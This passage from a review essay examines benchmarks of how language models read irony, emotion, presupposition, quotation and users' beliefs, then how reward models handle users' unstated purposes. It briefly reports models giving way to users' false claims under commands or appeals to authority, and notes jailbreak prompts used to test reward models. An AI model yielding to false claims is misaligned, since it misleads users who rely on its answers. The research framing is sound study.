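| Llama-3.1-8B | 47 | 51 | 70 | 77 | 70 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 44 | 55 | 82 | 78 | 72 |

Sato and colleagues took their human scores from Hu's study. GPT-4o scored below people on irony when given either of the two ordinary prompts, but matched them when given the summary of Grice. With that summary, it scored 94 per cent across all five kinds of remark tested, which was above the human score.

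These are good results, but a model could get many of the questions right by following a simple rule. By definition, every remark in the irony set means the opposite of what it says, so the set has no story in which the children are asleep and the father says the same words sincerely. A model that always rejected the literal meaning and chose the answer that fitted the unpleasant situation would do very well without considering the father. The same is true of the Henry story, which has no matching version in which he really had been reading.

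The effect of the prompts makes this worry more serious. According to the summary of Grice given to the model, a speaker whose remark seems to break the rules of conversation "must mean something more or different than the literal meaning". That is useful advice about conversation, but it also helps a model eliminate wrong answers in a test where the literal reading is almost never correct. Sato and colleagues tried other prompts to see whether any theory would raise scores. Telling GPT-4o to reason in line with graph theory, which has nothing to do with conversation, left its overall score at 84 per cent, the same as with no reasoning. Telling it to follow "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory", an invented theory in which meaning depends on how far apart people stand, raised the score to 90 per cent. Naming Grice's theory without summarising it also gave 90 per cent. The full summary added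 four points to that, so the content of the theory seems to matter too, but much of the improvement may come from the hint that speakers mean more than their literal words.

On deceit, however, the summary lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 77 to 66 per cent. This may be because it advises looking for a message that the speaker wants understood. That advice suits the father better than a liar like Henry, who needs his words taken at face value.

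Like Mistral, GPT-4o misjudged the story of the "really sharp" pupil, and it did so with every prompt in the main comparison. Sato and colleagues suspect that people would find the question hard too, because the story gives so little context. If so, a strong model's last few errors may be due more to the questions than to the model.

### Emotion and power

*CEI* (Contextual Emotional Inference; Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 scenarios. Each describes a situation in a few sentences, labels the speaker and the listener, and gives an ambiguous remark. The speaker may be the listener's equal, superior or subordinate. The remarks include sarcasm, mixed signals, strategic politeness, passive aggression and attempts to change the subject.

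In one scenario, a sibling keeps cancelling plans and leaving the speaker to cook. Tonight the sibling announces another evening out just before dinner, and the speaker says, "I can make dinner again, don't worry about me." The model has to choose the speaker's main emotion from joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. Three students who read the scenario chose sadness, surprise and joy. A more experienced annotator settled on sadness because resentment had built up.

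All seven models scored far below the human figure of 54 per cent on this task. Llama-3.1-70B came first with 25 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini each scored 19 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came last with 13 per cent, barely above the 12.5 per cent expected from random choice. Chun and colleagues conclude from the comparison with humans that pragmatic reasoning remains a major gap in models' abilities.

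The human figure does not support that conclusion very well, because it is the share of scenarios in which exactly two of the three students agreed, not how often a person gets the answer right. Individual students matched the final answer 61 per cent of the time, but their own votes had helped to decide it. A better comparison is how often two students agreed. Of the 900 pairs of answers across the 300 scenarios, 608 disagreed, so two students chose the same emotion only about 32 per cent of the time. The best model was not far behind at 25 per cent, though it had a slightly easier target because it had to match the majority where there was one.

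Six of the seven models still scored lower than a program that always answered "surprise", which is the correct answer in 23 per cent of the scenarios. Replies also counted as wrong if the researchers couldn't extract an emotion from them, which affected 37 per cent of Gemini's replies and 28 per cent of GPT-5-mini's. When GPT-5-mini reasoned step by step, they could extract an emotion from every reply, and its score rose to 24 per cent.

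GPT-4o interpreted up to 92 per cent of ironic remarks correctly in PragMega, while the models in CEI averaged 15 per cent on sarcasm, their worst category. The two tests used different models, but the much bigger difference is in the questions. In PragMega, a model only has to recognise that the father is annoyed by the noise. In CEI, it also has to decide whether someone who says "Well, that went... great" after a disastrous software update is sad, angry or disgusted. On ten occasions, models apparently noticed the sarcasm but answered "sarcasm" instead of choosing an emotion from the list, and the researchers converted those answers to disgust.

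A speaker's stance doesn't always depend on which emotion she feels. A junior employee who tells her manager "Sure, I'll handle the extra work this weekend" may be angry or sad, but in both cases she probably doesn't want to do it. In 94 scenarios, the three students each chose a different emotion, but in 34 of those they all rated the feeling as unpleasant. They might well have agreed if Chun and colleagues had asked whether the speaker was happy with the arrangement.

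CEI includes power relations but isn't well suited to testing whether models use them. Equals speak to each other in 217 scenarios, superiors speak to subordinates in 61, and subordinates speak to superiors in only 22. The situations and remarks vary with rank too. A minimal pair would keep the remark and swap speaker and listener, so that the manager says "Sure, I'll handle the extra work this weekend" to the junior employee. A manager is freer to refuse, so her "sure" is better evidence of willingness than the employee's.

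Another difficulty is that the students had to guess what the speaker felt, because there was no real speaker to ask. Chun and colleagues describe two earlier collections of sarcasm that rely on the writers' own labels instead. SARC contains Reddit comments whose writers marked them as sarcastic with "/s", while iSarcasm contains texts that their writers labelled later. Systems trained on SARC learned signs of sarcasm that differed substantially from those in iSarcasm. This makes sense, because writers add "/s" when they fear that readers will miss the joke, and they don't need it when their sarcasm is obvious.

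### Recognising an assumption and rejecting it

People also commit themselves to things they never assert. Someone who asks "How old is the current king of France?" takes for granted that France has a king, which linguists call a presupposition. A person who replies with an age accepts the presupposition, while one who replies "There is no king of France" rejects it.

Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared how models handle false presuppositions as speakers and as judges. As a speaker, a model answers a question that contains a false presupposition. As a judge, it sees the question, the presupposition spelled out, and an answer, and has to say whether the answer accepts the presupposition, rejects it or leaves this unclear. The questions were in German and concerned politically sensitive subjects. Human annotators had labelled the answers in two earlier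 studies, and their labels served as the standard, so there is no separate human score.

On one of the two sets of questions, Mistral-7B rejected the false presupposition in only 2 per cent of its own answers but judged over 30 per cent of answers correctly. Random guessing among the three labels would be right about a third of the time, so Mistral may not have been able to do either task, although Sieker and Zarrieß present it as an example of a model that is better at judging than at speaking. The comparison also favours judging because the judging prompt states the false presupposition, and a phrase such as "there is no" in the answer is then often enough to show that the answer rejects it. A model answering the question has to notice the false presupposition without being told that there is one.

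On this set, GPT-4o was about equally accurate at answering questions and judging answers, and it tended to get both right or both wrong on the same question. Its own answer had rejected the question's presupposition in 97 per cent of the cases where it judged an answer correctly, and in 3 per cent of those where it judged incorrectly. On the other set, the figures were 61 and 5 per cent. Llama-8B showed the reverse pattern on both sets, with its own answers more often right on the questions where its judgement was wrong.

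In a second test, fourteen models read a short story about fruit and chose between "the" and "a", or between "both" and "all". The right word depends on what the story has already established, much as English speakers say "the sun" because there is only one. Earlier work had shown that people reliably prefer the right word. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose it when they completed the sentence themselves, but their accuracy fell by 14 and 18 points when they judged completed sentences.

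Many of the smaller models, by contrast, did better as judges. A third test, on logical deduction, produced mixed results, though it has little to do with what a speaker takes for granted. Claude scored very low as a judge on that test, mostly because the researchers could interpret only 5 per cent of its replies.

These gaps matter for any test that only asks a model for its interpretation. A model might answer correctly that the copywriter doesn't gamble and still suggest a casino hotel when she plans a holiday. It might also avoid the casino hotel but give a poor answer when someone asks about her views.

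### Quoting harmful words to reject them

The distinction between use and mention matters in content moderation, where software looks for hateful or false posts to remove, because people who argue against such posts often repeat their words. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could tell the two apart. Its dataset contains 1,826 pairs, each with a harmful statement and a reply that challenges it. In one pair, a post describes the COVID vaccine as "an experimental gene therapy", and the reply calls this inaccurate. The two texts in a pair share a run of about 3.4 words on average, so a model can't distinguish them by the harmful phrase alone.

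The researchers gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention and asked it to classify each text. It mistook mention for use in 20 per cent of the replies to hate speech and 23 per cent of the replies to misinformation. It made the opposite mistake in about 4 per cent of harmful statements of each kind. On misinformation, GPT-3.5-turbo more often mistook use for mention. It misclassified only 8 per cent of the replies but half of the actual misinformation. A model that favours one answer can have a low rate of one kind of error, so both rates are needed to judge how well it distinguishes use from mention.

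Gligorić and colleagues did not test people on the same texts, but they cite earlier research in which people also struggled to tell whether someone was mentioning a fact or stating an opinion. People would therefore probably make some errors on these texts too, though it's hard to believe that many would read "this claim is inaccurate" as support for the claim.

The researchers then asked the models to decide, as a moderator would, whether each text was hate speech or misinformation. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the replies to hate speech and 10 per cent of the replies to misinformation. It flagged 15.8 per cent of the replies it had earlier misread as use, compared with 4.5 per cent of those it had correctly read as mention. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that the errors spread from one task to the other. The figures are consistent with that, but a confusingly written reply could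 also cause both mistakes without one leading to the other.

Their experiment with prompts is stronger evidence, because they varied what they told the model about the distinction. They gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention and told it that mentioning hateful or false words does not make a text hateful or false. They also tried giving it worked examples. In the fullest version, GPT-4 received all of this and reasoned step by step. The table shows the percentage of texts that it flagged.

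| Prompt | Replies to hate speech (wrongly flagged) | Replies to misinformation (wrongly flagged) | Hate speech (rightly flagged) | Misinformation (rightly flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.9 | 10.2 | 80.0 | 92.0 |
| Examples only | 5.0 | 5.3 | 79.8 | 86.1 |
| Definition and instruction only | 5.4 | 7.3 | 79.8 | 89.6 |
| Everything, step by step | 1.6 | 4.2 | 77.6 | 89.6 |

The fullest prompt removed more than four-fifths of the false alarms on hate speech and more than half of those on misinformation, but GPT-4 also missed slightly more of the harmful statements. So GPT-4 could apply the distinction much better than it did without these instructions. But some of the improvement may have come from the prompt also stating that quotations were allowed. Without that statement, a model might have recognised a quotation and still flagged it.

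Surface cues, which might explain the models' successes in PragMega, help to explain their failures here. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the replies that defended Jewish people, but under 1 per cent of those that defended migrants. It was more likely to flag replies that contained words such as "vaccine" and "mRNA", and less likely to flag those with blunt words such as "fake" or "lying", so a calm, well-informed correction ran a higher risk of removal than an angry one. Its decisions seem to have depended partly on the subject and partly on how bluntly the writer disagreed.

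GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25 per cent of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks and 10 per cent of those that didn't, although quotation marks ought to help. Gligorić and colleagues think that people quote word for word when the original is especially nasty, so these replies contain worse language. The pattern was similar for hate speech, but there may have been only seven replies with quotation marks, since all three models' error rates on them are multiples of one seventh.

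GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest. CEI and Sieker and Zarrieß's study tested newer models, but not on this kind of quotation, and success with irony or presupposition doesn't guarantee success with it. GPT-4's results are still a useful warning about method, because its judgements of use and mention were a poor guide to its moderation decisions. It classified 20 per cent of the replies to hate speech as use but flagged only 9 per cent as hateful.

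### Whose belief is it?

Linguists built datasets on commitment well before today's chatbots existed. In FactBank (2009), Roser Saurí and James Pustejovsky labelled events in news reports by how certain each source was that they had happened. If a newspaper writes that a spokesman denied a merger, the spokesman is committed to the claim that there is no merger, but the newspaper is committed only to the claim that he denied it. In CommitmentBank (2019), Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Mandy Simons and Judith Tonhauser collected passages in which a claim is part of a larger sentence, and had people rate how committed the speaker was to the claim.

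Someone who says "Ann doesn't know that the casino has closed" normally accepts that it has closed, while someone who says "Ann doesn't think that the casino has closed" doesn't commit herself either way. Only the verb differs, so a system could learn a good deal about commitment from a list of verbs. Gligorić and colleagues point out that datasets on speaker commitment don't fully cover the distinction between use and mention. A person can use hateful language in a question or a hint without committing herself to any factual claim.

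*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun et al., 2024) introduced KaBLE, a newer benchmark that tests whether models keep a person's beliefs apart from the facts. Its 13,000 questions cover 13 tasks and use true and false statements from ten fields. In the most revealing task, a user says that she believes something false and then asks whether she believes it. The correct answer is yes, because she has just said so, even though her belief is false.

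The models answered correctly 54.4 per cent of the time when the belief was the speaker's own, and 80.7 per cent of the time when it belonged to a third person, as in "James believes that". Changing "I" to "James" doesn't change the logic, so something else must explain the 26-point gap. On questions involving true statements, the models were right 85.7 per cent of the time.

Surface cues in the question can't easily explain this failure, because a program that just looked for "I believe that" and answered yes would get every question of this kind right. For the same reason, a perfect score would show very little about whether a model understood the speaker's stance. The errors are more informative, because they suggest that the models mixed up whether the claim was true with whether the user believed it.

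One plausible cause is chatbot training, because developers want assistants to correct users' mistakes. If a user says that she believes antibiotics cure colds, a well-trained assistant has a strong tendency to tell her that they don't, even when she has only asked what she believes. James isn't in the conversation, so there is less reason to correct him. If so, the models may well have represented the user's belief but produced the correction anyway. That would still be a problem for a nurse who wanted an accurate record of what a patient thinks. *Belief in the Machine* dates from October 2024, so its scores describe models that companies have since replaced.

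### How wording sways a model

A user who says that London "might be" the capital of France commits herself to less than one who says that it "definitely" is. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) studied whether such differences change how far models go along with a false claim. They replaced each of 3,458 facts with a falsehood and expressed every falsehood in 19 ways, which produced 65,702 statements. They tested 18 models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families.

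The ways of expressing a claim differ, among other things, in how committed the speaker is to it. They include plain statements, commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), suppositions ("Suppose London is the capital of France"), hearsay ("I've heard that"), reports of other people's beliefs ("My professor believes"), appeals to sources such as Wikipedia, emotional appeals and sarcasm.

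After each statement, the researchers asked whether Paris was the capital of France and, separately, whether London was. A model followed the user if it answered no about Paris and yes about London. It stuck to its memory if it gave the opposite answers. The researchers included only facts that the model had got right when nobody tried to mislead it, and measured how often it gave way:

$$\text{context-following rate} = \frac{N_{\text{user}}}{N_{\text{user}} + N_{\text{memory}}}$$

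Suppose a model follows the user on 30 facts, answers from memory on 60, and answers yes for both cities or no for both on another 10. Its rate of following the user is 30/90, or one third, because the calculation leaves out the 10 inconsistent cases.

Commands, emotional appeals and appeals to authority swayed the models significantly more than the average form did. Du and colleagues also list formal language among the effective forms. Weak statements, such as those using "might be", swayed the models significantly less than average, and they describe reports of other people's beliefs as ineffective.

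Some of these results are what we would expect if the models took account of commitment. A user who says "might" or attributes a belief to her professor has not vouched for the claim, and the models gave it less weight. But commitment doesn't explain the other results. "Definitely" expresses more commitment than a plain statement, yet it didn't stand out as persuasive. A formal tone made claims more persuasive, although it expresses no more commitment than a casual one. Sarcasm fits worst. Someone who says "Oh sure, everyone knows London is the capital of France" is making fun of the idea, so sarcasm ought to be one of the least persuasive forms, but Du and colleagues don't name it as one.

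Surface cues could also produce the sensible part of the pattern. Claims that follow "might" in ordinary text are less reliable than claims that follow "is", and a model can learn this without inferring anything about a particular speaker. Commands may work because developers train chatbots to do what users tell them, and "Remember that" is an instruction.

A low rate also doesn't necessarily mean that a model failed to understand the user. A model should answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, whatever the user thinks, and it may understand her perfectly while disagreeing. To test understanding, the researchers could keep their 19 forms and instead ask, "Does the user believe that London is the capital of France?" The answer should be yes after the plain statement, no after the sarcastic one, and unclear after "Suppose".

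Larger models in the Llama and Gemma families gave way to false claims less often than smaller ones. Versions trained to follow instructions mostly gave way less often than versions with only the initial training, but for Qwen3-8B the instruction-trained version gave way about 10 points more often. All of the models had 30 billion parameters or fewer, which is small compared with the leading commercial systems. If chat training does cause the resistance to false claims, it may help a model in this test and hurt it in KaBLE, where the model has to acknowledge a false belief without correcting it.

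### Disclaimers and professional roles

None of these benchmarks tests cases like the copywriter's. CEI comes closest on roles, since some of its speakers are employees or serve customers, but it scores the emotion behind a remark, not whether the speaker endorses what her employer sells. The hedges that Du and colleagues study resemble disclaimers, but they show how certain a speaker is about a fact, whereas "I don't gamble" limits what a listener should conclude about the copywriter's values.

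Most of the tests also require a definite answer. In PragMega, one explanation of the father's remark is right, and in KaBLE the user either holds the belief or doesn't. But roles and disclaimers often leave a person's stance open. For example, a casino's lawyer who tells a court that the casino never let teenagers play may or may not believe it. A good test would therefore need "can't tell" among the answers.

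The test would also need a case in which "can't tell" is the wrong answer. If the lawyer says the same words to her husband at dinner, with no client present and nothing to gain, she probably believes them. A model that had only learned to associate lawyers with doubtful sincerity would answer "can't tell" in both cases. The test could then add "speaking only for my client" to each remark. In court, the phrase should change very little because everyone already knows whom she represents, but at dinner it would be a good reason to answer "can't tell".

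## Can reward models take a user's purpose and role into account?

An assistant should write lively casino advertisements when a copywriter asks for them, and should tell a worried gambler the odds. Developers train assistants with reward models, which score possible answers. A good reward model therefore has to give the same casino slogan a high score for the copywriter and a low one for the gambler. It learns its scores from people's choices, so how well it can do this depends heavily on whether the training data record what those people wanted the answers for.

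### How a reward model learns from choices

Developers typically collect the data by showing someone a request and two possible answers and asking which is better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that these choices aren't ground truth the way answers to math problems are. People choose under particular instructions, sometimes in a hurry, and two reasonable people may disagree.

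The usual method for turning choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a utility *u*, a number for how good the answer is, and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(u(A) - u(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

If A and B have equal utility, people choose A half the time. If A's utility is higher by 1, they choose it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88 per cent. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to both utilities doesn't change the probabilities. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), points out that this amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward.

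Suppose the request is "Write a line about roulette at the Grand Casino." Answer A is a slogan, "Tonight could be your night." Answer B gives the odds: "On average, the wheel keeps about 3p of every pound you bet." A is 2 units better than B for people writing advertisements and 2 units worse for people who want advice on whether to play. So 88 per cent of the advertisers choose A, compared with 12 per cent of the advice seekers.

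If the data contain equal numbers of both and no record of who was who, A wins half the comparisons and the fitted gap is 0. The reward model then treats the two answers as equally good, which is not true for anyone in the data. If 80 per cent of the people are advertisers, A wins

$$0.8 \times 0.88 + 0.2 \times 0.12 \approx 0.73$$

of the comparisons, and the gap that fits this is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. That is half of what it should be for the advertisers, and it favours the wrong answer for every advice seeker. Collecting ten times as many choices in the same proportions would only measure the same gap more precisely.

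Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information like this, which affects people's choices but is not part of the reward model's input. A purpose stated in the request is part of that input. If someone had asked for "a line for our roulette billboard", the reward model could have learned to favour slogans for such requests and odds for others.

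Asking people why they chose something provides some of the information that the choice alone leaves out. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use the example of picking mushrooms, where a chef may want flavour and a collector an exotic look. They ask people which features mattered to a choice. If someone names colour and shape, the researchers infer that weight was irrelevant and add a training example in which the two mushrooms swap weights and the choice stays the same. The reward model then needed fewer comparisons, and in a user study the questions didn't significantly increase people's effort. But a stated reason may not reveal the person's purpose, since an advertiser and someone who just enjoys slogans could both say "I liked the punchy wording".

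### How one score combines conflicting purposes

With only two answers, the reward model simply sides with the majority. With more answers it may not. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, which takes its name from a voting rule. The Borda count of an answer *a* is its average chance of winning a comparison:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{b} p(a, b)$$

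Here *n* is the number of answers, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of people who choose *a* over *b*. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any answer any score.

Suppose there is a third answer, C, which states the odds in muddled legal prose, and suppose for simplicity that everyone with the same purpose makes the same choices. Advertisers, now 60 per cent of the people, like A best, then B, then C. Advice seekers like B best, then C, then A. The slogan A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time. The plain odds B beat A only 40 per cent of the time but beat C every time, an average of 70 per cent. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although most people prefer A to B. Without C, it would have scored A higher. Which purpose prevails can thus depend on which other answers are in the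 data.

Comparisons are also a poor guide to how much is at stake. In the earlier example with two answers and 80 per cent advertisers, suppose the slogan is worse for advice seekers by 10 units instead of 2, because some of them will lose their savings. The average gap in utility is now 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10, or −0.4, so the answer giving the odds is better on average. But advice seekers already rejected the slogan 88 per cent of the time, and that rate can't rise above 100 per cent. The slogan's share of wins therefore falls only from 73 to 70 per cent, and the fitted gap from about 1 to 0.9.

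Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a company asks its customers to rate a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American scheme for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most customers but badly hurts the few who need the money. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, however many there are.

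They then tested the effect of a missing purpose on real data from the AI company Anthropic, in which some people had picked the more helpful of two answers and others had picked the less harmful one. They trained reward models on these choices and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the choices about helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 52 per cent of the jailbreaks. The figure was 4 per cent for a model trained only on the choices about harm, and 25 per cent for one trained on both kinds mixed together and unlabelled.

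Another of their reward models predicted a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. On the separate sets of choices, the text explained 89 and 77 per cent of the variation in these scores, but on the mixture it explained only 53 per cent. A drop like this can be a sign that the data don't record some purpose that affected people's choices, but developers can't identify the purpose from it.

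### Separating the purpose from the preference

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, propose making the purpose explicit. In their scheme, the utility of an answer *y* depends on the user's intent *i*, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid i) = \sigma\big(u(i, y_1) - u(i, y_2)\big)$$

A user's request is only partial evidence of their intent. As in Andreas's account of how text is produced, the user starts with an intent and produces words, and a judge has to infer the intent from those words. Extra context, such as the user's role, can narrow the possibilities. For example, the best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. Pitis and colleagues note that people sometimes agree on only about 65 per cent of comparisons between answers, and they attribute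 part of this disagreement to unspecified context.

They then split a reward model's error into two parts. Let Δ be the true gap in utility between two answers and let a hat mark the model's estimate. If the user's real context is *c* and the model assumes *ĉ*, then

$$\left|\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}\right| \;\le\; \left|\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_c\right| + \left|\hat{\Delta}_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}\right|$$

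The first term on the right is the error the model would make even with the correct context. The second is the error from assuming the wrong context. Suppose a gambler wants advice, so the true gap between slogan and odds is −2. The model would estimate −1.5 for an advice seeker and +1.8 for an advertiser. If it treats her as an advertiser, its estimate is off by 3.8 units, of which 0.5 comes from its error about what advice seekers like and 3.3 from assuming the wrong purpose. A more general version of the bound averages over several possible contexts.

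This is a form of the triangle inequality, so it holds for any model and doesn't show which part is usually larger. It does make a trade-off easier to see. A more detailed context makes the answers easier to judge but is harder to infer from the request. At the extreme, the context could be "the preferred answer is B". Judging the answers would then be trivial, but inferring the context would be as hard as the original problem.

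### A test in which the purpose reverses the right answer

Pitis and colleagues built the Reasonable Preference Reversal data, a set of over 20,000 paired items, to test how well models judge answers when they know the context. Each pair has one request, two answers and two contexts, and the answer that is better in one context is worse in the other. Most tests of irony lack minimal pairs like these. A model that ignores the context can't score above 50 per cent.

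In one pair, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers vitamins and the history of Hawaiian pizza, and the other covers sales and supply chains. The context may be a short criterion, such as considering the economic impact on the food industry, or a scenario in which a student is writing either for a nutrition class or for a business competition.

The researchers fine-tuned an existing reward model based on Mistral-7B on about 34,000 examples from this data and one other collection. They tested it on requests that were not in its training data. The table shows the percentage of correct choices when the models were given the context.

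| Model | With a criterion | With a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, before fine-tuning | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| Mistral reward model, after fine-tuning | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| People (100 items) | 97.0 | 95.0 |

Without the context, every model scored between 49 and 52 per cent, so the gains must have come from the context. The scenarios were harder before fine-tuning, as expected, because a model has to infer from the student's situation what a good essay would contain.

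The model may not need to infer much from the context, though. In the pizza example, the business scenario mentions "economic benefits", and so does the answer about sales. The nutrition scenario mentions nutritional information and historical context, and the other answer contains "nutritional" and "historical". A program that chose the answer sharing more words with the context would get both versions right. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the data, and Pitis and colleagues say they made the better answer easy to identify from the context to avoid ambiguous items. Fine-tuning also raised the score on a separate dataset with different contexts, but only from 68 to 79 per cent.

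Matching words doesn't help a model when the user wants bad answers, as a teacher might to show a class what to avoid. In another experiment, the researchers told the models to look for poor examples and rate poor answers more highly. They used 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Although the fine-tuned model had become very good at matching an answer to a described need, the instruction lowered its agreement with the human choices only from 77 to 52 per cent, about halfway to the 23 per cent that a full reversal would have produced. Before fine-tuning, the model agreed 65 per cent of the time under the same instruction. GPT-4 Turbo came closer to a full reversal, going from 72 to 39 per cent.

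### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) proved in *MiCRo* that when groups with different preferences share a single Bradley-Terry score, some error remains no matter how large the model is. For example, with equal numbers of advertisers and advice seekers, a single score can predict only half of the choices between the slogan and the odds, while a model given each person's purpose could predict 88 per cent.

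Their own system learns several scoring functions from ordinary choices, and a small network sets the weight of each one for a given request and context. When they trained it on the preference-reversal data, it scored 82 per cent on the test items, compared with 66 per cent for a single function trained on the same choices. But when they trained both on a much larger general collection, the new system scored 81 per cent and the single function 80. Having several functions seems to help most when the training data contain many conflicting standards.

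A developer can also give the reward model a rule to apply. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained one to score answers by any written principle, such as preferring clear, concise language without jargon. They also built a test with 50 principles and report that existing reward models generalised poorly on it. A model like theirs is useful for a company that knows what it wants, but whoever writes the principle must first work out what standard (short answers, say) suits the purpose (quick customer service).

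Many facts about real users have nothing to do with their requests. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, tested six models with made-up user profiles based on the World Values Survey. A full profile contained about 200 statements about the user's values and four about her preferred style of answer. The best model scored over 99 per cent when the models saw only the relevant statements, but none scored above about 75 per cent with full profiles. The researchers had kept only items that GPT-4.1 got right when it saw the relevant statements alone, which partly explains the near-perfect score. The drop is still informative because the full profiles contained the same relevant statements.

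When one answer had the right values but the wrong style and the other had the right style but the wrong values, the models favoured style by 33 percentage points on average. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, since they had no instructions about which mattered more. Still, most people asking whether to have an abortion would presumably care more that the advice respected their values than that its tone was warm.

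The newest of these tests makes word matching harder. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four answers to each of 1,097 requests, varying style features such as how formal, detailed or technical the answers were. They then rewrote each request four times so that a different answer suited each version. For a question about armed robbery, one version asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. All four answers are about armed robbery, so the topic alone doesn't show which one is right.

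The best of 24 reward models picked the more suitable of two answers 70 per cent of the time. The highest score for picking the best of four answers was 49 per cent, compared with 25 for guessing. These scores are far below the 96 to 98 per cent on the preference-reversal data, but these models had no special training for the task. Zhou and Li also paraphrased each request twice. The best specialised reward model ranked the four answers identically for all three wordings in 58 per cent of cases, while Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model that ranked all four at once, did so in only 16 per cent. This measure is strict, since swapping the two worst answers counts as a change, but the results suggest that the rankings depended on the phrasing as well as on what the user needed. Language models wrote all the requests and answers, and Zhou and Li acknowledge that the results might differ with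 text from real users.

### When nobody states the purpose

In these tests, the model nearly always receives a description of what the user needs. The successes therefore show that reward models can respond to a stated purpose, particularly after training for it, but not that they can infer an unstated one. A reward model can also succeed without representing the user's stance. For example, it can prefer the slogan for a copywriter without information about whether she approves of gambling.

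Pitis and colleagues came closest to testing an unstated purpose when they returned to the choices from Chatbot Arena, where users rarely explain themselves. GPT-4 read each request and both answers and guessed a context. With these guesses, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose only from 77 to 78 per cent. Other models gained up to 8 points, mostly those that had started lower. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the user had chosen before it wrote the context, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose to 91 per cent. Some of that gain isn't evidence of better judgement, because a context written with the choice in view can reveal the choice. But the result is consistent with the idea that the model could use a good description of what a user wanted, and that GPT-4 couldn't supply one without seeing the choice.

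A reward model might instead infer the standard from examples of earlier choices. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes one that receives up to 64 such examples before it judges a new pair. When the examples consistently favoured the more harmful or dishonest answer, it followed this reversed standard with up to 89 per cent accuracy. Ordinary reward models, which don't adapt after training, couldn't do this. Another reward model might receive such examples and still judge mainly by the answers themselves. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test for this, which reverses the record of which answers a user chose but leaves every request and answer unchanged. The test uses cases where this reversal should also reverse the next prediction. The more often the prediction changes, the more the user's earlier choices influence the model.

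Earlier choices may not give a model enough information, even if it uses them. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that a model can't reliably infer a new person's preferences from choices between pairs alone, but can if it also knows how long each choice took. This is plausible because people tend to decide faster when they care more, and a choice alone doesn't show how much they care.

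Examples work best when they all reflect the same standard. Someone who always wants short answers will show it within a few choices, but the copywriter may want a slogan at work and the odds when her brother invites her to the casino. If her next request is "Write a line about roulette," her earlier choices support both readings, so the reward model needs some sign of which situation she is in. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on explicit criteria, whereas real users often reveal their intent only through the conversation or their behaviour. They leave that problem to future work.

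## Can an assistant tell what a user did for work from what the user likes?

Suppose the copywriter's shopping account shows three books about roulette. She may have bought them for fun, for the casino's campaign, as a present for her mother or to research an article on addiction. The record is the same in all four cases, but how much it reveals about her taste depends on why she bought them.

This example uses invented numbers, and articles instead of books. There is a 20 per cent chance that the copywriter enjoys roulette. When she reads for herself, she opens an article about roulette 50 per cent of the time if she enjoys the game and 5 per cent of the time if she doesn't. When she does research for the casino, she opens it 90 per cent of the time, whether or not she enjoys the game. The table shows the probability that she enjoys roulette, given what a system assumes about her purpose.

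| Assumed purpose | After one article | After three articles |
|---|---|---|
| She reads for herself | 71% | 99.6% |
| She reads for the client | 20% | 20% |
| Either, with equal probability | 27% | 23% |

The last row assumes that she read all three articles for the same purpose. The second and third articles lower the estimate in that row because someone doing research is much more likely to open every roulette article than someone reading for fun. A system that treats all reading as personal reaches a near-certain estimate that she enjoys roulette, and more of the same data raises that estimate further.

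### Learning from clicks and purchases

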